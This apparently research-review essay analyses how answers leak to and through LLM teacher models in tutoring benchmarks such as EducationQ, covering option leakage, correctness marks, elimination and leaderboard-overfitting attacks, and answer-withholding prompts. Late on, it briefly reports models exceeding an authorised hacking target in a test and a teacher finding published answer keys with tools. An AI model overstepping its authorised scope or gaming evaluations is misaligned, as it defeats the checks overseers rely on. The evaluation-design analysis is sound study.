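The contents of the options are harder to find. A search for the exact text would catch "$4243" in the student's second reply but miss "$4,243" in its fourth. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) includes a prompt for a related task, where GPT-4o hides the answer wherever it occurs in written reasoning. The prompt covers numerals, number words in several languages, amounts with units, decimals, fractions and stock phrases such as "the answer is". *Feedback Friction* (2025) masked the intermediate products as well as the answers in feedback on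 multiplication problems, because a student who has those products only needs to add them up.

In both cases the program hides the correct answer. A program that cleans a student's messages must treat all the options alike. If it removed only $4,243, the gap would reveal to the teacher that the student had just given the correct answer.

But removing every option can take away what the teacher needs to help. The $4,230 in the commission question is option F, but it is also the student's own result. Without it, the teacher can't see the student's only mistake, which was getting 4,230 from a division that gives 4,232. In the jury question, deleting "(Option G)" leaves "in the complaint itself", which is the content of G. Deleting those words too would remove the student's idea and leave the teacher with nothing to respond to. A sensible compromise, though it will still let some options through,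 is to always delete the letters and to delete the contents only where the student is plainly reading from the list, as when it compared E with F.

### Sending a summary of the mistake

Another approach, best suited to programming, is to withhold the student's words and give the teacher a description of the error instead. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) argues that a fixed check that compiles, runs and tests the code should decide whether a student's program is correct, and that the model should only put the result into words. Cupiał and colleagues likewise mention that a teacher could receive the error trace from a student's code. Neither the check's result nor the error trace depends on a list of options.

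In other subjects somebody has to write the summary. For the coat question it might be "took the second 20 per cent off the original price", which gives the teacher the error to work on without revealing an option. But if the model that writes the summary can see the options or the key, it can leak them. On question 240 it might report that the student's result was $13 too low, which would be false and would identify option E. Restricting the summariser to a short fixed list of error types (wrong operation, wrong starting amount, slip in the arithmetic, misread question) limits what it can leak, because it can then send only one of four messages.

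The summaries would also have to replace the student's replies during the dialogue, because most of the options came back through those replies. The teacher could then no longer ask about what the student had said, which is what *PIVOT* means by focusing, and little of the conversation would remain.

### Answering before seeing the options

The most thorough repair is to have the student answer the question in its own words and discuss it with the teacher before seeing the options in the final test. The student then can't quote the options during the discussion, which comes close to giving the teacher's input noninterference with respect to them. However, the correctness mark has to come from grading the free answer, because a mark based on a letter the student picked later would still depend on the options.

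Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. Raman and colleagues removed questions from MMLU-Pro that referred to the options, as in "Which of the following", or that did not end in a full stop or question mark. That left 7,130 of 12,032 questions, although they think they also removed some usable ones. This filter would remove question 961, which ends with "she should be found:", but keep the commission and jury questions. The commission question is easy to grade. The jury question is harder because a student might describe any timely way of making the demand, and the grader would need to know the law to judge the answer.

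Removing the options also changes how well the student does. EducationQ's student, Llama 3.1 70B, is one of the large models that Raman and colleagues tested, so its starting score would probably drop a long way and would no longer be comparable with published results. However, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested models on stories about who believes what, found that reasoning models did better without options because they stopped looking for ways to justify the choices in front of them. Qwen3-8B, which did not reason first, fell from 55.7 to 51.0 per cent. A similar problem arises in the final test, where a reasoning model sees the options and can work backwards from them. Raman and colleagues deal with this by making the model reply with a single letter, which is possible only for models that can answer without reasoning first.

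Withholding the question as well, as Li and colleagues do, also stops the options from returning through the student's messages. But their student did worse in chemistry and physics after the lessons than before. With GPT-5 as teacher, its score fell from 72.2 to 66.5 per cent in chemistry and from 71.9 to 68.9 per cent in physics. The score also dropped to about 67 per cent in both subjects when the student received only the list of syllabus points, so the teaching was not the main cause.

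A benchmark designer can choose among these arrangements, but the designer of a homework tutor often can't, because the pupil already has the worksheet and may paste the whole question into the chat, options included. The tutor's designer can still remove the options from the pupil's messages, but has to accept that the teacher model will sometimes see them.

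## What the correctness mark gives away

Even if a designer kept every option out of the student's messages, EducationQ's teacher would still receive the correctness mark, which depends on the answer key.

A mark of "Correct" tells the teacher that the student's letter is the right answer. The student in the study by Shi and colleagues answered 47.73 per cent of the 1,498 questions correctly before any help, so the teacher knows the right letter for about 715 of them. For the other 783, the teacher knows one letter that is wrong. The harm is limited because the student already has the right answer to those 715 questions, and the teacher can at most use the letter to keep the student from abandoning it.

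### How much one word can carry

Information is measured in bits, and one bit is what the answer to a yes-or-no question provides when both answers are equally likely. The average information in a message is called its entropy. For a student who is right with probability *p*, the entropy of the mark is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For a blind guess among four options, *p* is 0.25 and the mark carries 0.81 bits on average. "Correct" identifies the answer and carries 2 bits, while "Incorrect" rules out only one option and carries 0.42 bits, but comes up three times as often. For a blind guess among ten options, the average falls to 0.47 bits because the guess is wrong 90% of the time, which makes the mark easier to predict.

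EducationQ's student does much better than a blind guess, which makes its marks more informative. At an accuracy of 47 per cent, the mark carries 0.997 bits, just under the one-bit maximum for a message with two possible values. Someone who knew only the student's chosen letter and average accuracy would have about 1.84 bits of uncertainty about the correct answer to a four-option question, and the mark would remove more than half of that uncertainty.

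A teacher that can solve the question learns less from the mark, because it could have predicted the mark. The mark is most useful to the teacher on questions it cannot solve, where it has no answer of its own to leak, so a weak teacher is not automatically safe.

This information can reach the student only through the teacher's words. The teacher's instructions do little to prevent that, because they include a request for feedback where necessary but no mention of the mark. The teacher can state the mark outright, as in the commission question, or convey much the same thing by asking "Are you sure about that second step?" Shi and colleagues don't report how often their teachers did either.

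### What elimination alone could yield

A student that finds out its answer is wrong can improve its score without learning anything. In the coat question, the student chose A. If it is told that A is wrong and picks at random from B, C and D, it will choose the correct answer, B, one time in three while still treating the two percentages as if they cancel out.

Let *a* be the student's accuracy before the dialogue and *m* the number of options. A share 1 − *a* of the answers is wrong, and a random pick from the remaining *m* − 1 options corrects one in *m* − 1 of those. If the student never abandons a right answer, then

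gain = (1 − *a*) / (*m* − 1)

On GPQA Diamond, with four options and a starting accuracy of 46.97 per cent, elimination would yield a gain of 17.7 points. The best of the fourteen teachers achieved 12.63. On the MMLU-Pro questions, with ten options and a starting accuracy of 47.85 per cent, elimination would yield 5.8 points, and the teachers' gains ranged from 1.08 to 10.77. Only three teachers beat 5.8, one of them by less than a tenth of a point. The true elimination figure is a little higher, because some of these questions have fewer than ten options (the jury question has eight).

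This comparison favors the guesser, which never turns a right answer into a wrong one, while the real student sometimes did. Counting only the wrong answers that became right is fairer. Shi and colleagues publish the ratio of spoiled answers to corrected ones, from which we can work out the counts for the best teacher, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

| | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
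| Wrong before the dialogue | 105 | 678 |
| Corrections expected from random elimination | 35 | 75 |
| Corrections with the best teacher | 34 | about 166 |
| Right answers lost with the best teacher | 9 | about 27 |

On GPQA Diamond, five rounds with the best teacher corrected about as many of the student's answers as random elimination would have. On the MMLU-Pro questions, the student did more than twice as well with the teacher as random elimination would have.

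Even the MMLU-Pro result doesn't rule out elimination, because few students would find all nine remaining options equally plausible. The student corrected about a quarter of its wrong answers. A student that could narrow the nine options to four, always including the right one, would do as well by guessing randomly among them.

The result may also be lower than the formula predicts. The formula assumes the student hears about every wrong answer, which depends on the teacher, and language models often fail to rule out answers they have been told are wrong. In some of the experiments in *Feedback Friction*, models were told only that their answer was wrong and could try again up to ten times. On multiple-choice questions, they often kept choosing the same one or two options even after hearing that these were wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn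 LLM Reasoning*, found something similar in a small model that they had trained to solve mathematics problems in a single attempt. In about 70 per cent of the cases where it failed a problem five times running, it gave the same answer every time. The 17.7 points is therefore what one very simple strategy would achieve with the mark alone, not an upper limit or a forecast.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, used the same calculation to question claims that models can correct their own reasoning. In the experiments behind those claims, the model reviewed its answer and tried again, but the program consulted the answer key to decide when to stop. On a test of common sense with five options, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent after two rounds of this. Huang and colleagues replaced the model's second thoughts with random guesses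 from the remaining options and calculated that accuracy would reach 87.9 per cent. For GPT-4, guessing would have been the better method, at 91.0 per cent against 85.5. (Their printed formula divides by five in the first round, but their figures come from dividing by four and then by three, which is correct.)

None of this shows that EducationQ's gains came from leakage. Two methods can correct the same number of answers without correcting the same ones, and a student who was only eliminating wrong options would not have abandoned nine right answers on GPQA Diamond. The teachers' gains also differed widely, even though all the teachers worked from the same pre-test. If the correctness mark alone had produced the gains, they should have been much closer together.

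That last argument is incomplete, because the teachers may have differed in how plainly they told the student the mark. The teacher that announced it in the commission question also had the largest gain. One could check this in the existing dialogues by counting how often each teacher told the student that its first answer was wrong and comparing those counts with the gains.

### How repeated marks add up

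If the student gets a new mark after every attempt, each mark raises its expected score by the same amount. A student that starts at 47 per cent on four-option questions and guesses at random among the options it hasn't tried would reach 65 per cent after one mark, 82 after two and 100 after three. With ten options, it would need nine marks to reach 100 per cent.

EducationQ mostly avoids this problem. The program marks the student's letter only once, before the dialogue, and if the teacher later approves of another option, that is only the teacher's opinion. Other designs implicitly mark every round. In the study by Cupiał and colleagues, the teacher gives feedback only after a wrong answer, so receiving feedback tells the student that the answer was wrong. Elimination helps little on their tasks, which include olympiad problems and programming. *Feedback Friction* uses the same kind of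 loop on GPQA, where a student can identify the correct option after three wrong answers. One of its models, Llama 4 Maverick, ended at 96.5 per cent with written feedback from a model that had the answer, and at about 86 per cent when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

Even a score for a whole test reveals something about the individual answers. Organisers of machine learning competitions have studied this problem because participants submit answers to a test with a hidden key, see their score on a public leaderboard, and submit again. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that works without reading the questions. On a test of *n* yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits *k* random answer sheets, throws away those that score below half, and takes the majority answer to each question among the rest. The remaining sheets are on average slightly better than chance,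 and their majority is better still, with an advantage over chance that grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Four times as many submissions therefore give about twice the advantage, but only on the questions in that test.

Having more options slows the attack down. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that with *m* options the advantage is at most about √(*k*/(*mn*)) when the number of submissions is small. A ten-option test can thus withstand roughly five times as many scores as a two-option test. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) gives a practical method that comes close to this limit. In the simplest version, the attacker answers "1" to every question, keeps that answer sheet if the score is at least what guessing would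 give, and otherwise answers "2" to everything. The attacker can also choose all its submissions in advance, so limiting its ability to react to scores would not help.

The number of options still in doubt is what matters here. Feldman and colleagues tested their attacks on ImageNet, which sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, and did better by considering only the two categories that an existing model ranked most likely for each picture. Their best attack gained about 3 percentage points from 5,000 scores. EducationQ's student is in the same position when it can immediately rule out most of the ten options.

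A teacher model learns the answer key much faster from marks on individual questions than from a leaderboard score. A total score on 1,498 questions has 1,499 possible values and so carries at most 11 bits, while separate marks on the same questions carry nearly 1,500. A developer who keeps adjusting a teacher model to raise its learning gain on EducationQ sees only totals, so the answers leak slowly. They leak far faster in a homework system that marks every attempt at every question.

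The danger grows if the teacher retains earlier students' conversations. In a class of thirty working on the coat question, somebody will probably choose B, and from then on a teacher that sees everyone's letters and marks has the key. Limiting each student's attempts doesn't prevent this. Competition organisers have a similar problem with participants who open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyses Blum and Hardt's proposed defence and concludes that the amount of test data it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The simplest precaution is to start each student's conversation with an empty context.

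### What a designer can do about the mark

The most direct remedy is to withhold the mark from the teacher as well. Nothing in the teacher's input then comes directly from the key, but the teacher must judge the student's work for itself and may cast doubt on right answers. Huang and colleagues show how much misplaced doubt can lower accuracy. When their program no longer used the key to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one round of reviewing its own answers. GPT-4's fell only from 82.0 to 79.5. The review prompt told the models to find problems with their answers, which probably made the drops larger, and a separate teacher might judge better than a model reviewing itself. Still, much of the mark's value lies in protecting right answers, and removing the mark removes that protection.

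A designer can also hold the marks back until the final answers are in. Competitions do this with a private leaderboard, which ranks the entries on separate data after the contest closes. This suits a benchmark, because a mark that arrives after the post-test can't affect the score, but it works less well for homework, where a pupil may spend the whole session building on a mistake. Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a compromise for leaderboards. It shows a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, so the leaderboard's error grows far more slowly with the number of submissions. The Ladder would work for developers who repeatedly test a teacher on the same benchmark, but it has no obvious equivalent for a single question, where the only possible improvement is from wrong to right.

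EducationQ holds a dialogue after both right and wrong answers, so the start of a conversation doesn't reveal the mark to the student. This precaution is useful, and its only drawback is the extra computing time. But it hides the mark only if the teacher behaves the same way in both cases, which is unlikely when the teacher has been given the mark. Opening every dialogue with the same question, such as "How did you get there?", would help in the first round, but after that the teacher's choice of what to question will reveal the mark.

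The remaining option is to leave the mark in place and measure its effect. This requires a control that EducationQ lacks, in which students get the same number of rounds but no teaching. If the program sends "try again" only after wrong answers, the message reveals that the answer was wrong. If it sends "think about the question once more" after every answer, students get extra attempts but no information about the key. Running both versions would show how much of a gain comes from repetition and how much from the mark. A teacher would then have to beat the version with the mark before anyone credited the difference to teaching. That is a demanding standard for a teacher that seldom reveals the mark, but a gain that meets it is hard to attribute to repetition or the mark.

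The case for such a control doesn't depend on multiple-choice questions. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares a conversation of *K* turns to asking the model the same question *K* separate times. A model that gets several tries will sometimes succeed by luck, so Cupiał and colleagues also measured repeated attempts without feedback. *Feedback Friction* comes closest to providing a control for EducationQ's material. On GPQA, three Llama models gained only 6.6 to 13.1 points more from written feedback by a model that had the answer than from being told only that they were wrong. EducationQ would need just one set of control runs for all fourteen teachers, because the student and the questions are the same for each.

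A control matters more when the student is a model in training. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems, giving only "try again" as feedback after each wrong answer, and the models' success over several attempts rose by up to 14 per cent compared with ordinary training. To encourage the models to revise their reasoning, they rewarded them for trying different answers. On multiple-choice questions, the same reward would also encourage models to try the options one by one.

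Experiments with human learners need a minimal control for the same reason. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026), 400 adults practised writing equations for fencing problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation and whether their own was right. Two other groups also received an explanation, and for one of them it included a language model's account of their particular mistake. Neither kind of explanation reliably improved on the first group's feedback. A fourth group talked through each problem with a tutor that asked guiding questions, and scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the groups with explanations on test questions like those they had practised. Without the first group, readers could easily have credited the explanations with learning that came from practice and seeing the correct answer.

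## What the teacher knows without the answer, and what it lacks

Even if a designer closes every route described so far, so that the student's messages no longer carry the options and the teacher gets no correctness mark, the teacher still has the question. It may be able to answer that question itself, so withholding the options only keeps it from leaking answers it cannot work out.

### A simple model

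Let *a* now be the share of questions that the teacher answers correctly on its own. A teacher with the key can leak the right answer to every question, but without the key it can do so only for the share *a*. Withholding the key therefore prevents correct leaks on the other 1 − *a*.

On EducationQ's 1,498 questions, a teacher with *a* = 0.4 could still leak about 599 right answers, so withholding protects the other 899. With *a* = 0.95, the teacher could leak about 1,423, and the same code protects only 75 questions, about a twelfth as many.

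The lower figure is realistic for the study, because its best teacher, the same model as the student, answered fewer than half of the questions correctly even when it could see the options.

The model counts the questions on which a teacher could leak the answer, but a teacher won't leak it every time. If it reveals one in ten of the answers it has, withholding cuts the leaks from 10 per hundred questions to 4 with the weaker teacher and 9.5 with the stronger one. This assumes that a teacher is as likely to reveal an answer it worked out as one it found in its prompt. It is probably less likely, because a teacher that comments on one step without solving the whole question has no answer to reveal. The model also leaves out wrong answers. A teacher that can't solve a question may confidently pass on its own mistake, which doesn't leak the correct answer but doesn't help the student either.

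### What current models can answer

The strongest models of 2026 answer nearly all GPQA Diamond questions correctly. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 96.0 per cent for that model, which means it missed about 8 of the 198 questions. Five other models in the same comparison scored between 92.6 and 94.6 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 87.5 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 86.8 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, both open models.

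OpenAI's comparison used the highest reasoning effort, which a tutor that has to reply promptly may not have time for. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tested eleven models with reasoning switched off or turned down to its lowest setting. Gemini 3.8 Flash still got 89.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 88.7 on GPQA. The small open models did much worse, with Qwen2.5-7B, for example, getting 42.6 and 31.6 per cent. A school running a small model on its own computers may therefore still be near *a* = 0.4, while one that pays for a leading model is near the other end of the range.

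### Taking the options away

All of these models could see the options, but EducationQ's teacher cannot. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave leading models GPQA Diamond questions without the options, and a panel of five models judged whether each free answer matched the reference. Eleven of the models had also answered the same questions as multiple choice. Their average accuracy fell from 66 per cent with the options to 51 per cent without them, and the best score fell from 91 to 77 per cent.

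We can use these figures to separate the effect of withholding the answer key from the effect of withholding the options. A teacher that sees the options but not the key can leak the answers it works out in the usual multiple-choice format. If it sees neither, it can leak only the answers it works out from the question alone.

| Per hundred questions | Average of the 11 models | Best score |
|---|---|---|
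| Protected by withholding the key | 34 | 9 |
| Also protected by withholding the options | 15 | 14 |
| Still within the teacher's reach | 51 | 77 |

Withholding the key keeps far fewer answers from the best model than from the average one, but withholding the options keeps about as many from both. With a strong teacher, then, withholding the options is more useful than withholding the key. If GPT-6 Astra also lost 14 points without the options, it would still answer about 82 per cent of GPQA Diamond correctly from the questions alone. This is a guess, because a model that makes so few errors may lose fewer points.

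The drop in accuracy without answer options varies between tests. On 480 questions about professional work in *ORQA* (2026), three leading models scored 78 to 80 per cent with options and 71 to 73 without. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots scored 86.9 per cent on questions about the news with options and about 70 or 71 without. Raman and colleagues found an even wider gap for large models.

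Part of any such drop comes from questions that make no sense without their options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked human annotators which questions were specific enough to answer without options and had only one right answer. Only 126 of the GPQA Diamond questions passed with both annotators. On the rest, even a very able teacher may not know what is being asked, so withholding the options does protect against leaks, but the teacher can hardly help either. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole drop, because accuracy still fell by more than 20 per cent on the questions that passed, where the best of the 2025 models got 60 per cent.

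The options also contain clues to the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it got 41 per cent of MMLU-Pro right, where guessing would give about 10 per cent. They suspect the clues come from the wrong options that GPT-4-Turbo wrote for that benchmark, because the same method did much worse relative to chance on the older MMLU.

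Strong models seem to rely less on such clues. Eltahir and colleagues gave models three MMLU-Pro questions at once, with all thirty options in a single list, so that ruling out a few weak options no longer settled a question. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 42.6 to 25.0 per cent, but Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 89.8 to 88.6. On GPQA, with five questions to a list, Gemini fell further, from 88.7 to 81.2. The right answers were still in the list, so the test measures how well a model recognises an answer among many, which is easier than producing one without options.

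But a teacher behind the barrier doesn't need to produce the exact answer, because the student can match a rough one to the list. Yan, Sawada and Goyal (2025) tested a similar setup in *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*. Six open models answered each question with the options hidden, then a model that saw only that answer and the options picked the best fit. On GPQA Diamond, Phi-4 got 51.5 per cent this way, compared with 58.1 in the usual format, and Qwen2.5-32B got 42.4 compared with 47.0. Of the three smallest models, one did slightly better than in the usual format, one did much better, and one lost two points. These losses are smaller than Chen's, perhaps because a matcher can choose the right option for an answer that a strict judge would reject, and can also guess right one time in four. So free-answer scores probably understate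 what a teacher can leak to a student who has the list.

In a real dialogue, where the student quotes an option or two as in the jury question, the teacher will be somewhere between the two formats.

### Memory and tools

A teacher that saw the question in training may remember the answer, and perhaps the options too, so withholding the options would achieve nothing. One test is to rewrite the questions and see whether scores fall. In *VeRA* (2026), sixteen models averaged 79.27 per cent on the original GPQA Diamond questions and 79.42 per cent on 871 rewritten variants. If the models had relied heavily on remembering the originals, they should have done worse on the variants.

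This is only weak evidence. Language models validated the variants' answers, which is one reason the researchers don't use the comparison as a test of familiarity. It also can't measure how many questions a model has memorised, because a model may remember an original and still be able to solve the variant. The result does suggest that memory adds little to *a* on this benchmark, since the models could solve about as many questions without it. Memory matters more for questions a teacher cannot solve and for those with a faulty key. For example, working out the commission question gives $4,232, so a teacher that answered $4,243 without seeing the options must have remembered it.

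Tools can raise *a* further. Anyone can download GPQA and MMLU-Pro with their answer keys, so a teacher with web search may find the question it is discussing. A teacher that can read files may also find the key if the program stores the questions in a folder the teacher can open. SemiAnalysis lists scores for one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, of 42.7 per cent without tools and 60.0 with them. Some of those 17 points may come from calculations and honest research, and some from finding published answers. The scores don't separate the two, but both weaken a barrier, because either way the teacher gets an answer that the designer meant to keep from it.

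Telling the teacher not to look is a weaker precaution than taking the tool away. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target when a hacking task was hard or impossible. Without OpenAI's usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Tutoring is a much milder task, but the difference shows how much compliance can depend on the model.

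### What the student loses

A teacher without the answer may give worse help. Cupiał and colleagues give the most detailed evidence. They used each of thirteen open models, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, as both a student and a teacher, which makes 169 pairs. In the main experiment, the teachers had neither the answer nor a solution, but they did receive the results of running the student's code on programming tasks and a report of the errors in the student's grid on grid puzzles.

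The researchers tested retries without feedback, described earlier, and retries with comments from the same model that played the student. The table shows the average rise from the first attempt to the tenth, in percentage points.

| Task | Retries only | Comments from the same model | Comments from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
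| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retries alone produced roughly half of what the best teacher achieved. The last column somewhat overstates the teachers' results because it uses whichever teacher turned out best for each student. Comments from the same model added only 1.5 to 6 points over retrying alone, as we would expect if a useful teacher has to know something the student doesn't.

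But a model's ability to solve a problem is a poor guide to its ability to teach it. Cupiał and colleagues compared pairs of teachers working with the same student on mathematics problems, and the teacher that solved fewer problems itself taught better 41 per cent of the time. The choice of student accounted for 80 to 96 per cent of the variation in gains, and the choice of teacher for only 1 to 13 per cent. Withholding the answer therefore handicaps the model that matters less, although for a given student the best teacher still beat the worst by 9 to 16 points.

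In the versions where teachers received the answer or a full solution, the researchers used four Gemma 4 models in all sixteen teacher-student pairings. The scores below are the cumulative percentage of problems solved, averaged over the ten attempts, so students score higher if they solve problems earlier.

| Task | Teacher has neither | Teacher has the answer | Teacher has the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
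| Olympiad mathematics | 42.8 | 47.5 | 47.1 |
| Programming | 54.7 | – | 55.6 |
| Language puzzles | 15.1 | 33.1 | – |
| Grid puzzles | 30.3 | 32.8 | – |

Giving the teacher the answer made a large difference only on the language puzzles, where students had solved 46.3 per cent by the tenth attempt, compared with 19.5 per cent without it. The teachers were also weakest on these puzzles. The largest Gemma model solved only about a tenth of them at the first attempt, but between roughly 40 and 60 per cent of the problems in each of the other tasks. In programming, the test results already showed what was going wrong, and a reference solution added almost nothing. In mathematics, a full worked solution was no more useful than the answer alone, which is surprising if access is meant to help the teacher find the student's mistake.

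Teachers with more access also leaked more often. For the mathematics problems and language puzzles, the researchers gave another model the solution, the student's attempt and the teacher's reply, and asked it whether the reply leaked something that made the problem trivial. No teacher leaked in more than 5 per cent of its replies. Leak rates were consistently lowest for teachers without access, and the difference was mostly in the smaller models.

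Even if only 5 per cent of replies leak, many problems can be affected. A student that fails nine times gets nine replies, and if each had an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking, 37 per cent of such students would receive at least one leak. That is an upper limit, since 5 per cent was the worst rate and many students stop sooner. The definition of a leak is also generous. Cupiał and colleagues print a dialogue about a grid puzzle, a task the audit left out, in which the student had to arrange four copies of a shape in a cross but rotated some of them incorrectly. The teacher, gpt-oss-120b, gave the correct rotation for all four, and the student solved the puzzle on its next attempt. The researchers present this as an example of useful correction, but it is a leak by the definition used here, because the purpose of the puzzle is to work out the rule. Teachers in the main experiment had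 no answers, so this one presumably worked out the rule from the examples, and restricting access to the answer key could not have prevented the leak.

Students' higher scores when the teacher had the answer don't necessarily reflect better teaching. The students were retrying the same problem, so steering them more accurately toward the answer would also have raised their scores. The gain was largest on the language puzzles, where the teacher had the answer but no explanation of it. That makes it easier to steer students toward the answer than to diagnose their mistakes.

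### When the student has to manage alone later

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *SocraticPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter student model on multiple-choice science questions. When the student's first answer was wrong, a teacher commented and the student tried once more. They then tested the student on other questions without the teacher.

Giving the teacher the correct answer made the trained student worse in most of the paper's comparisons. The paper gives two reasons. Even when told not to reveal the answer, the teacher may give hints that fit only that solution, and how often it does so depends on how well it follows instructions. Knowing the answer can also lead the teacher to work backwards from it to a hint instead of looking for where the student's reasoning went wrong. In the coat question, such a teacher might write that the final price should be a little below the original.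 This is true and leads the student to B, but it doesn't address the student's mistaken idea about percentages.

The explanation is plausible, but Liu, Pan and colleagues didn't count how many hints were of this kind. Their prompt was also fairly weak, since it only told the teacher to prefer hints over revealing the answer. Access to the answer did help in one case, when a model with 8 billion parameters acted as its own teacher in chemistry. They conclude that the answer can improve guidance if the teacher uses it to find the student's error and keeps it out of the hint.

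This result is reasonably consistent with the one from the language puzzles. A teacher that has the answer can help more students solve the current problem, though those students may learn less that they can use on the next one. A designer who looks only at accuracy after the help would give the teacher the answer, but one who cares about later work would be more reluctant.

Another part of *SocraticPO* deals with leaks that the designer can't prevent. The student earns 1 point for a correct answer at the first attempt. For a correct answer after help, it earns only the average reward of the first attempts in the same batch. Suppose the student gets 60 of 100 questions right at once. It then earns 0.6 for each question it gets right after help. If help rescues 20 of the other 40, the average reward over all 140 attempts is

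(60 × 1 + 20 × 0.6) / 140 = 0.51

Training strengthens an answer in proportion to how far its reward is above this average. The reward for an unaided success is 0.49 above it, and the reward for an assisted one is only 0.09 above. If the teacher gives away the answers and all 40 second attempts succeed, the average rises to 0.6 and the assisted answers have no advantage, so the scheme doesn't need to detect the leak.

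With a larger model as teacher, the student averaged 76.2 per cent across four sciences when assisted answers earned a reduced reward, and 70.6 per cent when they earned full reward. Ordinary training with no teacher gave 73.9 per cent, which was better than training with help at full reward. A fixed discount of 20 per cent recovered only part of the loss, at 72.6 per cent. The largest difference was in biology, which had just 50 test questions, but the reduced reward still led by almost 4 points when biology was excluded.

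Only people who are training a model can use a reward scheme like this. A school can't discount a pupil's homework in the same way, or at least not as precisely. The field evidence on tutors with worked solutions is also less discouraging. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, pupils who used GPT Tutor, which had the solution to every problem, largely avoided the later loss, though this may be because it was instructed to give hints.

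### The dilemma

Withholding the answer key protects most against leaks on questions the teacher can't solve, which are also the ones where it is least able to help. It can then leak the correct answer only by luck, but it may also be unable to see where the student went wrong. Giving it the key would improve the help but bring back the risk of a leak. When the teacher can solve a question, withholding the key hardly changes either the risk or the quality of the help.

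The dilemma is less severe for mistakes that a teacher can spot without knowing the answer. In a dialogue from *SocraticPO*, the student had to choose the most stable of four materials from a table of their properties, and picked C. The teacher pointed out that the student had given C the density that the table lists for A, and told it to check the values again. The student then chose B, which was right. The teacher needed only the table and the student's words to notice this mistake. Likewise, a teacher can ask what amount the second 20 per cent is taken from without working out the price of the coat. On the specialist questions in GPQA, the student more often goes wrong because it lacks some piece of knowledge, and a teacher that also lacks it can offer little help.

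Withholding the answer key matters less every year for ordinary school mathematics. A leading model can solve nearly all of the problems without the key, so withholding it takes little help away from the pupil and does little to prevent leaks. Whether the pupil gets the answer then depends on what the teacher does with the answer it has worked out.

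## What instructions not to reveal the answer add

An instruction not to reveal the answer limits what the teacher may write, so it can cover an answer that the teacher has worked out for itself. Withholding the options, or any other control on what the teacher reads, cannot remove such an answer. A designer can also tell the teacher not to steer the student by confirming a proposed option, narrowing the range of possible answers, or praising one idea more warmly than another.

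However, an instruction only helps if the teacher follows it, and it covers only what its author thought of. EducationQ's instruction, for example, bans correct answers but doesn't mention confirming or narrowing. A teacher also has to know the answer to be sure of not revealing it. A teacher that hasn't worked through the coat question might ask the student to take 20 per cent off 120, thinking this is a first step when it is the last one the student needs. The instruction is therefore easier to follow with the key than without it, which is a problem for a designer who wants to use both safeguards.

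### A prompt for hints about videos

In *Find, Fix, Reason*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) wrote an unusually detailed instruction for a teacher model that helps train a smaller one. The student, which has 7 billion parameters, sees 16 frames of a video and tries each question eight times. A program checks every attempt against the answer key. After a wrong attempt, the teacher, GLM-4.5V, receives the question, the key and the student's reasoning. It can fetch a frame, enlarge part of one or retrieve a segment of the video before it writes a hint. The student then tries again.

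The teacher is frozen, so training changes only the student. If the teacher were also trained and rewarded for the student's success, it could learn to give answers away.

Many of the questions ask about something plainly visible, such as the colour of an object or the number of people in a room. It is hard to give a hint about the colour of a cube without naming the colour. In early tests, even leading models tended to leak the answer when they tried to correct a mistake, so the researchers added several kinds of constraint.

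The prompt starts by forbidding the teacher to state or imply the answer, finish the student's reasoning, or describe events in the video that the student hasn't already noticed. It also bans phrases such as "the answer is" and "you should select". The ban on phrases is crude, since a teacher can avoid them all and still leak the answer. The rule on counts, colours and objects has a bigger gap. The teacher may not name any of these unless the student has already mentioned them, so if a student wavers aloud between two objects, the teacher may name the right one. The withheld options reached EducationQ's teachers in much the same way.

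The instructions then give pairs of bad and good hints. For a counting question, the bad hint is "There are exactly 3 people in frame 15", and the good one is to recount the people between frames 13 and 17. For a question about why a ball stopped, the bad hint is that it hit a wall, and the good one is to study how the ball interacts with its surroundings. The good hints give the student a task instead of a fact, but some still reveal part of the solution. One tells the student to find which paths cross a stationary cylinder, which reveals that the cylinder matters.

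Stricter rules apply to anything directly visible. For questions about colour, the teacher may only ask the student to look again at the object's appearance. For questions about a count, it may ask for a recount but not give a number. For questions about whether something is present, it may neither confirm nor deny it. If a single frame settles the question, the teacher may draw attention to the moments around that frame but not describe the frame itself.

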